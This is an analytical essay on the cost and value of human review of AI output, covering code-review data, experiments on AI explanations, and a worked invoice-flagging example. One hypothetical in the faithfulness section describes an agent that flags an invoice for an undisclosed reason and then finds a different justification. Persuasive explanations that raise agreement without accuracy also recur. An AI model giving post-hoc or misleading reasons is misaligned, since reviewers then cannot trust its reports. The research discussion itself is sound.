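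Software companies have the most data on review work, though much of it comes from firms that sell tools to developers. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) collects some of this data. The analytics company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. The median review took 441.5% longer, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. If both figures are right, reviewers spent longer on some changes while letting others through unread.

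*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a much smaller effect. Across 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This figure counts rounds, while the Faros figure measures the length of a review, which can include days when a change is waiting for a reviewer. The Faros figure may therefore reflect long queues more than extra time spent checking.

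According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), academic studies reach opposite conclusions about whether agents' code changes are larger, are accepted more often or take more effort to review. Many of these studies use the same collection of pull requests (proposed code changes), but their results depend on which agents and projects they include. A company that wants to know how much effort it spends reviewing agents' output will have to measure it.

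Osmani also cites the analytics company GitClear, which found that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users but are only about 12% more productive than they were a year earlier. Osmani attributes the gap to review work, but the comparison doesn't support that, because the first figure is a difference between users and non-users, while the second is a change in the same users over time.

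Osmani is more convincing on why agents' code is slow to check. An agent usually discards its reasoning when it finishes, so the reviewer has to work out what the change was for as well as whether it works. Osmani would refuse to review a change until the person submitting it has stated its purpose and shown that the code runs, since that person can do this more easily than the reviewer.

An explanation saves more time when several people have to check the same thing. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that the author of a scientific paper structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If the clerk, a manager and an auditor all check the flag on invoice 4471, they spend a total of 42 minutes if the flag is unexplained and 9 minutes if it is explained.

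### Checking AI peer reviews

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how long experts take to judge detailed AI criticism. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The work took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. The scientists specialised in the relevant subfields and also wrote comments, so an author or editor could take quite a different amount of time.

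The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated, so a vague one could fail even if it pointed to a real problem. They then judged whether the correct ones mattered and had enough evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, got a combined score of 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer raised.

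An AI review contained 4.2 criticisms on average, so at nine and a half minutes each, checking them all would take about 40 minutes. That seems a good use of time for a paper that took months to write, unless most of the criticisms are trivial. The scientists found that AI reviewers often exaggerate minor issues. The time account doesn't include this problem because q counts only wrong recommendations, and a correct but unimportant one takes just as long to check.

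Adding a second AI reviewer gives people more to check and may turn up little that is new. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. Code review tools may overlap less. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four of them on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by just one of the four. A team that uses all four will probably catch more bugs but will also have far more flags to go through.

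### Length as a cost

Kim and colleagues reproduce an AI criticism of a method's numerical stability. It quotes the manuscript, the source code and a software library's documentation, with a paragraph of comment on each. A human reviewer's criticism of the same paper is two sentences long. The AI version takes longer to read, but the author can see exactly which lines of code it is about. Extra text is worthwhile if it saves more checking time than it takes to read.

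The four-sentence explanation for invoice 4471 is 60 words long and takes 18 seconds to read at 200 words a minute. That leaves most of the two minutes in the time account for opening the message and understanding it. If the agent put the same facts in an 1,800-word report, reading it would take 9 minutes and the saving would fall from 8.1 minutes to 1.1. The clerk would spend the extra time on every flag, including the correct ones.

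Making the explanation as short as possible would also be a mistake. The clerk can read the sentence about the shared mailbox in about four seconds and learn where an amendment could be. Without it, the clerk might search places the agent had already checked, or never think of the mailbox.

Limiting the number of points an agent makes can also help. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8 and one had 72. An agent that has to choose its five most important points leaves the reader less to sort through, provided it chooses well.

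### Sending only some cases to a person

A company can also reduce the total time people spend on review by sending them fewer cases. Osmani recommends matching the amount of review to the damage a mistake could do. A change to a configuration file might get an automatic check and a quick look, while a change to payment code gets tests, two different AI reviewers and a person who knows that system. On Osmani's own open-source projects, coding agents first sort incoming changes by risk. Osmani then spends a few minutes confirming the low-risk changes and devotes most of the review time to the rest.

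For invoices that nobody would otherwise have looked at, the company can drop explained flags for an excess below the break-even figure of €7.42, as long as flags for small excesses are right about as often as flags for large ones. It could also let the agent act alone when it is confident, which is safe only if its confidence is reliable.

It is harder to predict which pull requests will take a lot of work to review than which will be accepted. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), models using only the information available when a pull request opened were very good at predicting acceptance, but much worse at predicting the number of comments or the time to merge. The researchers suggest that comments and merge time depend heavily on who is available and how each team works.

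*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It finds that agents' pull requests tend either to merge at once or to fail after repeated rounds of review. According to Osmani, about 28% of the 33,707 pull requests it covers merged almost instantly, and simple signals such as file types and the size of the change worked well for identifying those that took a lot of effort to review.

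A model that predicts acceptance doesn't necessarily predict quality. If it learned from reviewers who approved changes without checking them, it will pass the same bad changes they did.

If the easy invoices no longer reach the clerk, the rest will take longer to check on average, so the agent may appear to save less time per item even as the total hours fall. Nobody will notice mistakes among the invoices the clerk doesn't see unless someone checks a few of them. Checking ten randomly chosen dropped flags a month would take the clerk about 69 minutes if they came with explanations.

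## What adding a reason does to reviewers' decisions

If reviewers ignore recommendations because they come without a reason, adding a reason should make reviewers follow them more often. Their decisions should also improve, as long as the advice is mostly good. To test this, an experiment has to give some reviewers a bare recommendation and others the same recommendation with a reason. Comparing explained advice with no advice isn't enough, because the advice might help just as much without a reason.

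### More agreement without better decisions

MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, hosted one such test. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions by 228 screeners about which of 48 health proposals should advance to the next stage. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

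The screeners didn't ignore the bare recommendations. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), the consultancy Okoone's summary of a later version of the paper, reports that screeners agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time whether or not it gave a rationale, compared with 54% when they worked without it. On those figures, the advice changed decisions much more than the rationale did.

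An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, distinguishes between objective criteria, which screeners could judge from facts, and subjective criteria, which required personal judgment. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds or recommended passing it.

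The researchers judged the screeners' decisions against those of an expert panel. In the 2025 paper, AI recommendations improved screeners' decisions, and adding a rationale gave no further benefit. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the revised version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with a rationale did not. Screeners who saw rationales rejected more proposals that the experts wanted to keep. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person goes against bad advice.

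The two versions therefore differ on whether explained advice is better than no advice, but neither shows that the rationale helped. The expert panel is also an imperfect standard, because nobody knows which of these early ideas would have succeeded.

When the AI failed a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to override the AI, especially if they had a rationale to read. Some screeners may have used the rationale to look for mistakes, or those who already disagreed may have gone looking for support.

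GPT-4's rationales may have been too persuasive, and a more neutral explanation might have done better. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Participants used a short table of facts about a person to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

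The neutral explanation produced the clearest increase in reliance, while the extreme version produced no clear increase. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. The researchers had expected more persuasive text to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Toning down the language is unlikely to solve the problem, because neutral wording was enough to make people agree more.

Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, which can leave accuracy unchanged. In the invoice example, 62 of 100 flags are right and 38 are wrong. Suppose a clerk who sees flags without explanations follows 50 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The clerk decides 68 cases correctly by following 50 right flags and rejecting 18 wrong ones. Suppose the agent then adds a fluent paragraph to each flag, and the clerk follows 56 right flags and 26 wrong ones. Agreement rises from 70 flags to 82, but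 the clerk still decides 68 cases correctly, now by following 56 right flags and rejecting 12 wrong ones.

The explanations also took time to read, which the experiment's main timing measure left out because it started only after the whole text had appeared, word by word. Even so, people who saw the extremely persuasive version took much longer to answer.

Having a second AI do the review might not prevent explanations from raising confidence without clearly improving accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models tried to predict another model's output. Their average confidence rating rose from 3.33 in the baseline condition to 3.92 when they had a prose explanation along with other information about the model. Their accuracy rose from 35.8% to 39.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

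### Reasons that lead people to reject advice

Employees at a large multinational fashion company followed advice less when they could see how the system worked. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment with employees who decided how many products to send to each store. The experiment compared an interpretable model, whose workings the employees could follow, with an uninterpretable one that performed about as well. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the uninterpretable model and made better decisions with it.

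To find out why, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 people at the company, including 10 of the decision makers. They concluded that the interpretable model encouraged **overconfident troubleshooting**. An employee who can see how a model works may overestimate how well they understand a complex process and reject a good recommendation because of a flaw that isn't there. For instance, an employee might notice that a model weights last month's sales heavily, remember that last month was unusual, and cut the order, without knowing that another part of the model already allows for this.

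Drawing on the interviews, the researchers also argue that employees are more likely to trust and follow a model they can't understand if respected peers helped to develop and test it. They call this social proofing. An uncertain employee can then rely on the judgment of colleagues with similar knowledge and experience.

This experiment is less direct evidence about explanations than the one at MIT Solve, because it compared two different models instead of adding a reason to the same advice. The account of social proofing also comes from interviews, so it is plausible but untested. If it is right, a company could increase acceptance of unexplained invoice flags by having an experienced clerk help test the agent. The other clerks would learn that the flags are generally worth attention, but not whether the flag on invoice 4471 is right.

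The content of a reason can also lead people to reject the wrong recommendations. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted gender and others task-relevant factors. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

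An explanation can reduce overreliance on an AI in one way and increase it in another. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with help from an AI, and showed some of them feature attributions. The researchers counted how often people switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. Feature attributions directly reduced these mistakes, presumably by helping people evaluate the advice. But they also made people see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the result, and people who saw it this way made more of these mistakes. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one.

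The researchers controlled who saw an explanation but not how much people trusted the AI or held it responsible, so those links are only correlations. The finding about responsibility is still a concern for any company that relies on a person to answer for the decision. A clerk who reads a confident reason for holding an invoice may feel that the agent has already made the decision.

### How explanations affect lay people and doctors

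*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of a large study of skin diagnosis, separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photos of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photos, and the AI was right about 10 of them. One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, which is slightly more than a bare recommendation. The other groups also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar photos with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how many percentage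 points each group's accuracy changed after seeing the AI's output.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This is consistent with the explanations making people defer to the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad. The overall differences between the formats were not statistically significant, but when the AI was wrong, the written explanation caused a significantly larger loss than the plain answer.

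The written explanation did better because the AI was right five times out of six. With an AI right only 62% of the time, like the invoice agent, the same effects would give a negligible gain of 0.3 points with a written explanation and a loss of 0.2 points with the plain answer. This calculation assumes that people would treat a less accurate AI the same way, but they might become more careful if they noticed its mistakes.

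The misleading explanations mostly described features that were in the photo, but they treated ambiguous ones as signs of disease. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that one half didn't match the other. A lay person can see the mismatch but doesn't know how much it matters. GPT-4V, which wrote the explanations, is now an old model, and the researchers say their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

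The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task: naming the disease in each photo without a list of options. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and about 21 points more often with it. The gain was largest with the plain answer (about 26 points) and smallest with the written explanation (about 18). Zewe reports in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only the AI's prediction. But the difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that adding a written explanation didn't improve the physicians' accuracy beyond the plain answer.

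Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the physicians' expertise. But the physicians got only 11.5% of cases right on their own, so their accuracy couldn't fall much. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This is better evidence that expertise helps, because both groups faced the same difficulty.

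The written explanations helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could be useful in a clinic where doctors ask a specialist about cases they are unsure of. For lay people, the explanations made confidence a worse guide to whether they were right when the AI was wrong.

### The average effect is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combines 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) in which people chose between fixed options. On average, people who had AI advice with an explanation did better than people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had the same kind of advice without an explanation by only 0.09 standard deviations.

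If people's scores typically varied by 10 percentage points around the average, 0.09 standard deviations would be 0.9 points. A company that compared using an explained AI with using no AI would see the larger effect, and could easily credit the explanation with an improvement that came mostly from the advice.

Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear methods of assigning people to groups. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant.

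Haag also compared feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals (which show what change in the input would have changed the AI's output) and found no significant difference between them. After Haag removed five unusual results, the average stayed about the same (0.10) and most of the variation between studies disappeared. So the experiments conflict less than they appear to from their headlines, and most are compatible with a small benefit. The analysis doesn't cover rationales written by language models as a separate type, so it doesn't show whether those do better or worse.

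### Why people may avoid an explanation

People don't always want to know the reason for a recommendation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, using an AI's predictions of who would default. Some explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the AI, even though following its recommendation would have made the most profit.

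When participants' bonuses depended on loan repayment, they still wanted the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as willful ignorance, since people who didn't know how the AI reached its prediction could follow profitable advice with a clear conscience. Participants avoided the explanations less when Chan described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, which supports this interpretation.

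In a second experiment, people avoided explanations for a different reason. They undervalued them even when an explanation would have complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. According to Chan, they didn't think through how they would use each thing the explanation might reveal, which is a failure of contingent reasoning.

This makes clicks a poor measure of an explanation's value. Suppose the invoice agent showed its reasons only after the clerk pressed a button. The clerk might rarely press it even if the reasons were useful, either because the clerk didn't guess that they would mention an unread mailbox, or because the clerk had a daily invoice target and preferred not to find a problem that takes time to resolve.

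### What could reconcile the results

People's ability to check the reason explains more of these results than any other single factor. At MIT Solve, the rationale increased agreement on subjective criteria, where screeners had no fact that could prove the rationale wrong. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, the explanation that reduced overreliance was a line that visibly crossed a wall when it was wrong.

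Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes another explanation that didn't make checking easier. An AI summarised a passage and explained its summary, but studying the explanation took about as much effort as doing the reading task, and people tended to accept the AI's decision instead.

Many of the explanations also contained no new evidence. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote its explanations from the same facts that participants could see in the table. At MIT Solve, screeners had the proposals in front of them. In both cases, the explanations could suggest how to interpret the facts but added little that reviewers couldn't have found on their own. By contrast, an explanation for invoice 4471 that cites the contract price may give the clerk a fact they don't have at hand, and they can confirm it by opening the contract.

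Expertise probably matters partly because it makes checking easier. A lay person who reads that a mole is asymmetrical can only decide whether to believe this is a bad sign, but a doctor can weigh it against other features. In Zewe's article, the dermatology study's lead author says that a clinician compares the AI's answer with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

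But expertise didn't protect people at MIT Solve, where the rationale had similar effects on 72 experts and 156 community screeners. The researchers counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an expert, including its financial sponsors, so some of these experts may have known little about health. Even specialists can fail to benefit from good advice, though. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment with an AI that was more accurate than about three-quarters of radiologists. The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate.

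The effect of a bonus depends on what people expect to find. A larger bonus reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, but in Chan's study a bonus for repayment led people to avoid information that could have made the profitable choice uncomfortable. Paying reviewers for good results therefore doesn't guarantee that they will read the reasons.

The type of task determines which mistakes an explanation will encourage. The MIT Solve rationales made screeners more willing to reject proposals, which is bad for a competition meant to find unusual ideas. Okoone reports that the researchers think similar explanations could be useful in fraud detection or compliance, where an organisation may want people to be more cautious. With invoice flags, the same tendency would lead reviewers to miss fewer overcharges but wrongly hold more payments.

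These factors could also explain why the fashion company's employees followed the interpretable model less often, while the MIT Solve screeners agreed more when they had a rationale. Employees who could see how a model worked had something specific to object to and knew the stores well enough to object. A written rationale gives the case for one conclusion, so a screener has to come up with the opposing case without help. This is only a guess, since no experiment here compared both kinds of explanation on the same task.

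### Making reviewers commit first

Cognitive forcing is a design technique that requires people to think before they accept advice. For example, the system can hide its recommendation until the reviewer has entered a decision. The reviewer then has an independent view to compare with the recommendation, and the company has a record of what the advice changed.

To test the effect of order, the dermatology study had some participants diagnose each photo alone and then see the AI's answer. Others saw the AI's answer first and then reconsidered their diagnosis with the answer hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either lay people or physicians.

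Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. They report that showing the AI's answer first led to worse results when that answer was wrong. It also seemed to produce more "deferential" participants, who were right only on photos the AI also got right. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI went first, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. Among physicians who saw written explanations, it was 19 points higher.

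The researchers call this "clear evidence" for having people decide first, which is too strong. Each lay participant saw only two wrong answers from the AI, and the physicians saw two or three. Someone who ignored the AI but found those photos difficult would also count as deferential. The results give a company some reason to have people decide first if its main concern is the AI's rare mistakes, but they don't show that average accuracy would improve.

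In the heart-sound trial that Neely describes, physicians who had to commit to an answer first ended up with lower scores, which is evidence against the practice. This is possibly because people become attached to an answer once they have given it, which would do the most harm to reviewers with weak judgment. In the dermatology study, lay people who deferred to the AI had been less accurate without it than the others (65.8% versus 72.5%), so the people who most need good advice are also the most likely to follow the AI when it is wrong.

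Making a judgment before seeing the AI's result can still protect a reviewer from blame. Mock jurors in Penn State's study were less likely to blame a radiologist who had also read the scan beforehand. A hospital might value a record of that first reading even if it didn't make decisions more accurate.

The main drawback is the extra time. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on logic questions in which some measures against overreliance worked but made people take longer to decide. If the clerk had to review each invoice in full before seeing the agent's explained flag, the total would be 18.9 minutes: 15 for the review, 2 for reading the flag, and an average of 1.9 for dealing with wrong flags. That is more than the 15 minutes the clerk would need without the agent, and nearly three times the 6.9 minutes for an explained flag that the clerk sees immediately.

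A lighter version would ask the clerk for a first impression instead of a full decision. If the clerk spent one minute noting anything suspicious on the invoice, the total would be 7.9 minutes per flag. Zewe's article suggests a similar process for diagnosis, in which the user enters a hypothesis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. But a first impression may not help with invoice 4471, because the clerk can't tell that €48.20 is too high without knowing the contract price.

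The company could also require a full independent review for a random tenth of the flags, which would bring the average to 8.1 minutes per flag. It could then see how often the clerk's own decision differed from the agent's and which was right. On the other flags, the clerk would still see the agent's reason before forming a view.

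## What "actionable" means

An actionable explanation lets the reviewer check a recommendation with little effort or choose a better action than they would without it. Whether an explanation is actionable depends on the reviewer and the decision as well as the wording. For example, a clerk can check a claim about the contract price if they have access to the supplier's contract. Otherwise, they can only decide whether to believe it.

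### Interpretable, faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is interpretable if the reviewer can understand it. Suppose the invoice agent flags every price more than 20% above the contract price. The clerk can understand this rule and apply it by hand, since €48.20 is 20.5% above €40.00. But the decision depends on whether the supplier agreed a new price, and the clerk still doesn't know that.

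A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output. Fok gives the example of a large linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A list of the weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could realistically use it to check whether a particular answer is right.

An unfaithful explanation, one that misstates the system's real reasons, can still be useful. Suppose the agent flagged invoice 4471 because this supplier had made mistakes before, and only then found the contract price to justify the flag. The clerk could still open the contract and see the €40.00. For a single decision, Fok considers faithfulness less important than being able to check the answer. Faithfulness matters more over many decisions, because people who know a system's real reasons can learn where it tends to go wrong.

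A persuasive explanation makes the reviewer more likely to agree. Fok describes an AI that judges whether film reviews are positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. One review praises the special effects and the theme but calls the film terrible at the end, and the AI classifies it as positive. Someone who looked only at the highlighted praise would have a good reason to agree, and would have to read the whole review to find the mistake.

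Some researchers use "actionable" in another sense. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) mentions definitions under which an explanation is actionable if it helps people change an outcome. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that an extra €5,000 of income would have led to approval. The applicant can act on that, but the loan officer doesn't learn whether the rejection was right.

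Sometimes the same sentence helps both the supplier and the clerk. If the agent reports that it would not have flagged invoice 4471 at €40.00 a unit, the supplier knows how to avoid the flag and the clerk has a price to look up. But a supplier with an agreed amendment shouldn't change the invoice, and the clerk can't tell that from the sentence.

### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help reviewers only so far as they let them verify the answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

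1. The goal is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.
2. To achieve this, the reviewer has to accept the AI's right answers and replace its wrong ones. Knowing how often the AI is right isn't enough, because someone who always defers to it will be exactly as accurate as the AI.
3. The reviewer therefore needs a way to tell whether this particular answer is right, short of doing the whole task.
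4. An explanation helps if it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task.
5. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which rarely makes checking easier. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one.

A maze is the clearest case. If the question is whether a path to the exit exists and the AI draws one, a person can check the line and has to solve the maze only if the line crosses a wall. Fok compares this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which are hard to solve but have solutions that are quick to check.

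Even in a maze, the line can only show that a path exists. If it crosses a wall, there may still be another path, so the person has to look for one. The explanation doesn't have to be complete, though. Fok expects that a line covering 90% of the route would make checking easy enough to be useful.

The argument is harder to apply when the question is which of three exits is closest. A path to one exit doesn't help much, because the person still has to find the other two. Fok predicts that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve the problem. That seems too optimistic, because a person could compare the three paths but would have to trust that each was the shortest route to its exit.

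The reviewer also has to know enough to recognise a right answer. Fok draws on psychologists' research showing that a group can solve a puzzle with a provable answer if just one member can solve it and show the others why the answer is right. The right decision on a loan application may have no such proof, however well someone argues for it.

### The evidence from earlier studies

Fok and Weld tested their argument against 29 tasks from earlier studies. For each task, they recorded whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether it led the person and the AI together to do better than either alone.

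| Could people verify the answer? | Tasks | Clear gain over person and AI alone | Gain, but also without the explanation | No such gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 24 | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes were the mazes, two sets of factual questions and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the three unclear cases, people and the AI together did better than either did alone, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

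The pattern is striking, but five successes are not many, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Some of those decisions were difficult. In one study, people answering questions about long documents did not benefit from written rationales, and Fok and Weld classified the rationales as unverifiable. In another study with a similar task, people could interact with the AI, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations as verifiable. Being able to ask follow-up questions may well make checking easier, but the pattern would be more convincing if someone who didn't know the results had sorted the studies.

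The three unclear cases also show that people working with an AI can do better than either would alone, without verifying anything. Fok gives the example of experienced photographers, who know that a camera's automatic exposure often goes wrong in snow. They override it there and rely on it elsewhere, without checking the camera's answer each time. This makes the third premise too strong, although Fok doubts that explanations often give people this kind of knowledge.

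### Predictions about the future

A reviewer can't verify a prediction about the future when making the decision. If an AI predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, nobody can yet know whether it is right. Six of the 29 tasks involved such predictions, in stock prices, lending, pretrial detention and reoffending. Explanations did not produce complementary performance in any of them, as the argument implies.

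But a reviewer can often check the facts behind a prediction. Suppose the agent recommends refusing credit to a customer who has paid late three times this year. The clerk can't verify that the customer will default, but might discover that two of the late payments belong to another company with a similar name. Fok accepts that explanations can expose a fatal flaw, for instance when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Such obvious flaws are rare. Even when the doctor finds one, the diagnosis could still be right, so the doctor would have to start again.

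Most later results fit the argument, including those for MIT Solve's screeners and the dermatology study's lay participants, who had little way to check the AI's reasons. Chan's loan experiments are harder to reconcile with it, because some explanations could have improved participants' decisions even though nobody could verify that a borrower would repay.

### The value of an explanation in euros

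Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of a decision. To use their method, someone has to list the possible situations, how likely each one is, the available actions, and what each action costs or gains in each situation. The most that any explanation could add is then

maximum value = best average result using all the information − best average result knowing only the odds

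If the flag on invoice 4471 is typical, there is a 62% chance of a real overcharge and a 38% chance of an agreed price rise. The clerk can hold the invoice or pay it. Paying a real overcharge loses the company €8,200 if it never gets the money back. The cost of wrongly holding the invoice depends on the supplier, so the table uses two invented figures.

| Average loss on the invoice | A wrong hold costs €1,500 | A wrong hold costs €20,000 |
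|---|---|---|
| Hold without checking | €570 | €7,600 |
| Pay without checking | €5,084 | €5,084 |
| Decide after a perfect check | €0 | €0 |
| Most that a check can save | €570 | €5,084 |

If a wrong hold costs €1,500, perhaps in late-payment charges, the clerk should hold the invoice even without checking. A perfect check would only prevent wrong holds, which saves 0.38 × €1,500 = €570 on average. If a wrong hold costs €20,000 because the supplier stops deliveries, the clerk should pay unless a check confirms the overcharge. A perfect check would then save 0.62 × €8,200 = €5,084 on average.

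These limits depend only on the decision, so they are the same for every explanation, and a company can calculate them before it builds anything. If the excess were €10 instead of €8,200, a perfect check would save at most €6.20, and €4.60 of that would go on the clerk's time even if the flag were explained.

### What people do with the explanation

Guo and colleagues propose two further measures. The human-complementary value is how much useful information people don't use in their own decisions. The behavioural value is how much people's results change when they get the explanation, and measuring it requires an experiment.

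The clerk from the earlier example of a fluent paragraph shows why these measures are useful. The paragraph led the clerk to follow more right flags (56 instead of 50) but also more wrong ones (26 instead of 20), so accuracy stayed at 68%. If every flag were for an €8,200 excess, the average losses would be:

| Average loss per flag | A wrong hold costs €1,500 | A wrong hold costs €20,000 |
|---|---|---|
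| Clerk with bare flags | €1,284 | €4,984 |
| Clerk with the paragraph | €882 | €5,692 |
| Behavioural value of the paragraph | €402 | −€708 |

The paragraph makes the clerk hold more invoices, which helps only when wrong holds are cheap. When they are more expensive, the clerk's own judgment saves only €100 per flag compared with paying every invoice, so a better explanation could save up to €4,984 more.

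The paragraph isn't actionable, even though it improves the clerk's decisions when wrong holds are cheap. The manager could do better by telling the clerk to hold every flagged invoice without reading anything, which would lose only €570 per flag. A good test of an explanation is whether it would have been different if the flag had been wrong or the agent less reliable. The paragraph fails this test because it would have been just as fluent an argument for holding the invoice.

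Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly on their own. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this second result, because the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect.

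The result for fake reviews needs some caution, because highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The uncertainty ranges for real and random highlights overlap, so much of the gain may not have come from what the explanation showed.

### Does an explanation have to be verifiable?

Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld on this point. They start with the mathematical result that a perfectly rational reviewer learns nothing from an explanation computed from the model's inputs and output if the reviewer already has both. But real reviewers overlook facts and run out of time, so an explanation can still help them use the information they have.

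In their view, verifiability is a good guide to usefulness only when an explanation helps by directly revealing the right answer. An explanation can also change how people use other information. For instance, a statement of the AI's overall accuracy doesn't help people verify anything about the case at hand, but it could lead them to rely more on their own knowledge.

Suppose a wrong hold costs €20,000 and the clerk believes that 95% of flags are right. The clerk will hold the invoice, with a true average loss of €7,600. After reading in the invoice message that only 62 of the last 100 flags were right, the clerk should pay it instead, which reduces the average loss to €5,084. Reading that sentence saves €2,516 on average, although the clerk knows no more than before about whether this flag is right.

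The contract price can help even if the clerk doesn't check it, because it shows how much of the bill is in dispute. The clerk could then hold back only the €8,200, whereas with a bare flag they wouldn't know how much to hold back. If the smaller hold kept the supplier delivering and reduced the cost of a wrong hold from €20,000 to €1,500, the average loss would fall from €5,084 to €570.

Fok and Weld's claim still holds for the narrower question of when explanations let a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, but Guo and colleagues count any improvement in the person's decisions. A company may be happy with a smaller improvement, so an explanation is actionable if it either makes the recommendation easy to check or leads to a better choice.

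### What doctors and teachers would do with information

Mansi and colleagues asked nine doctors and five computer science teachers what they would do with different kinds of information, in interviews that averaged 72 minutes. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined using one that places students in courses. Each looked at a mock screen and described how they would reach a decision.

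The researchers compiled a catalogue of 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that people would take with them. These are some of the entries:

| Information | What people would do with it |
|---|---|
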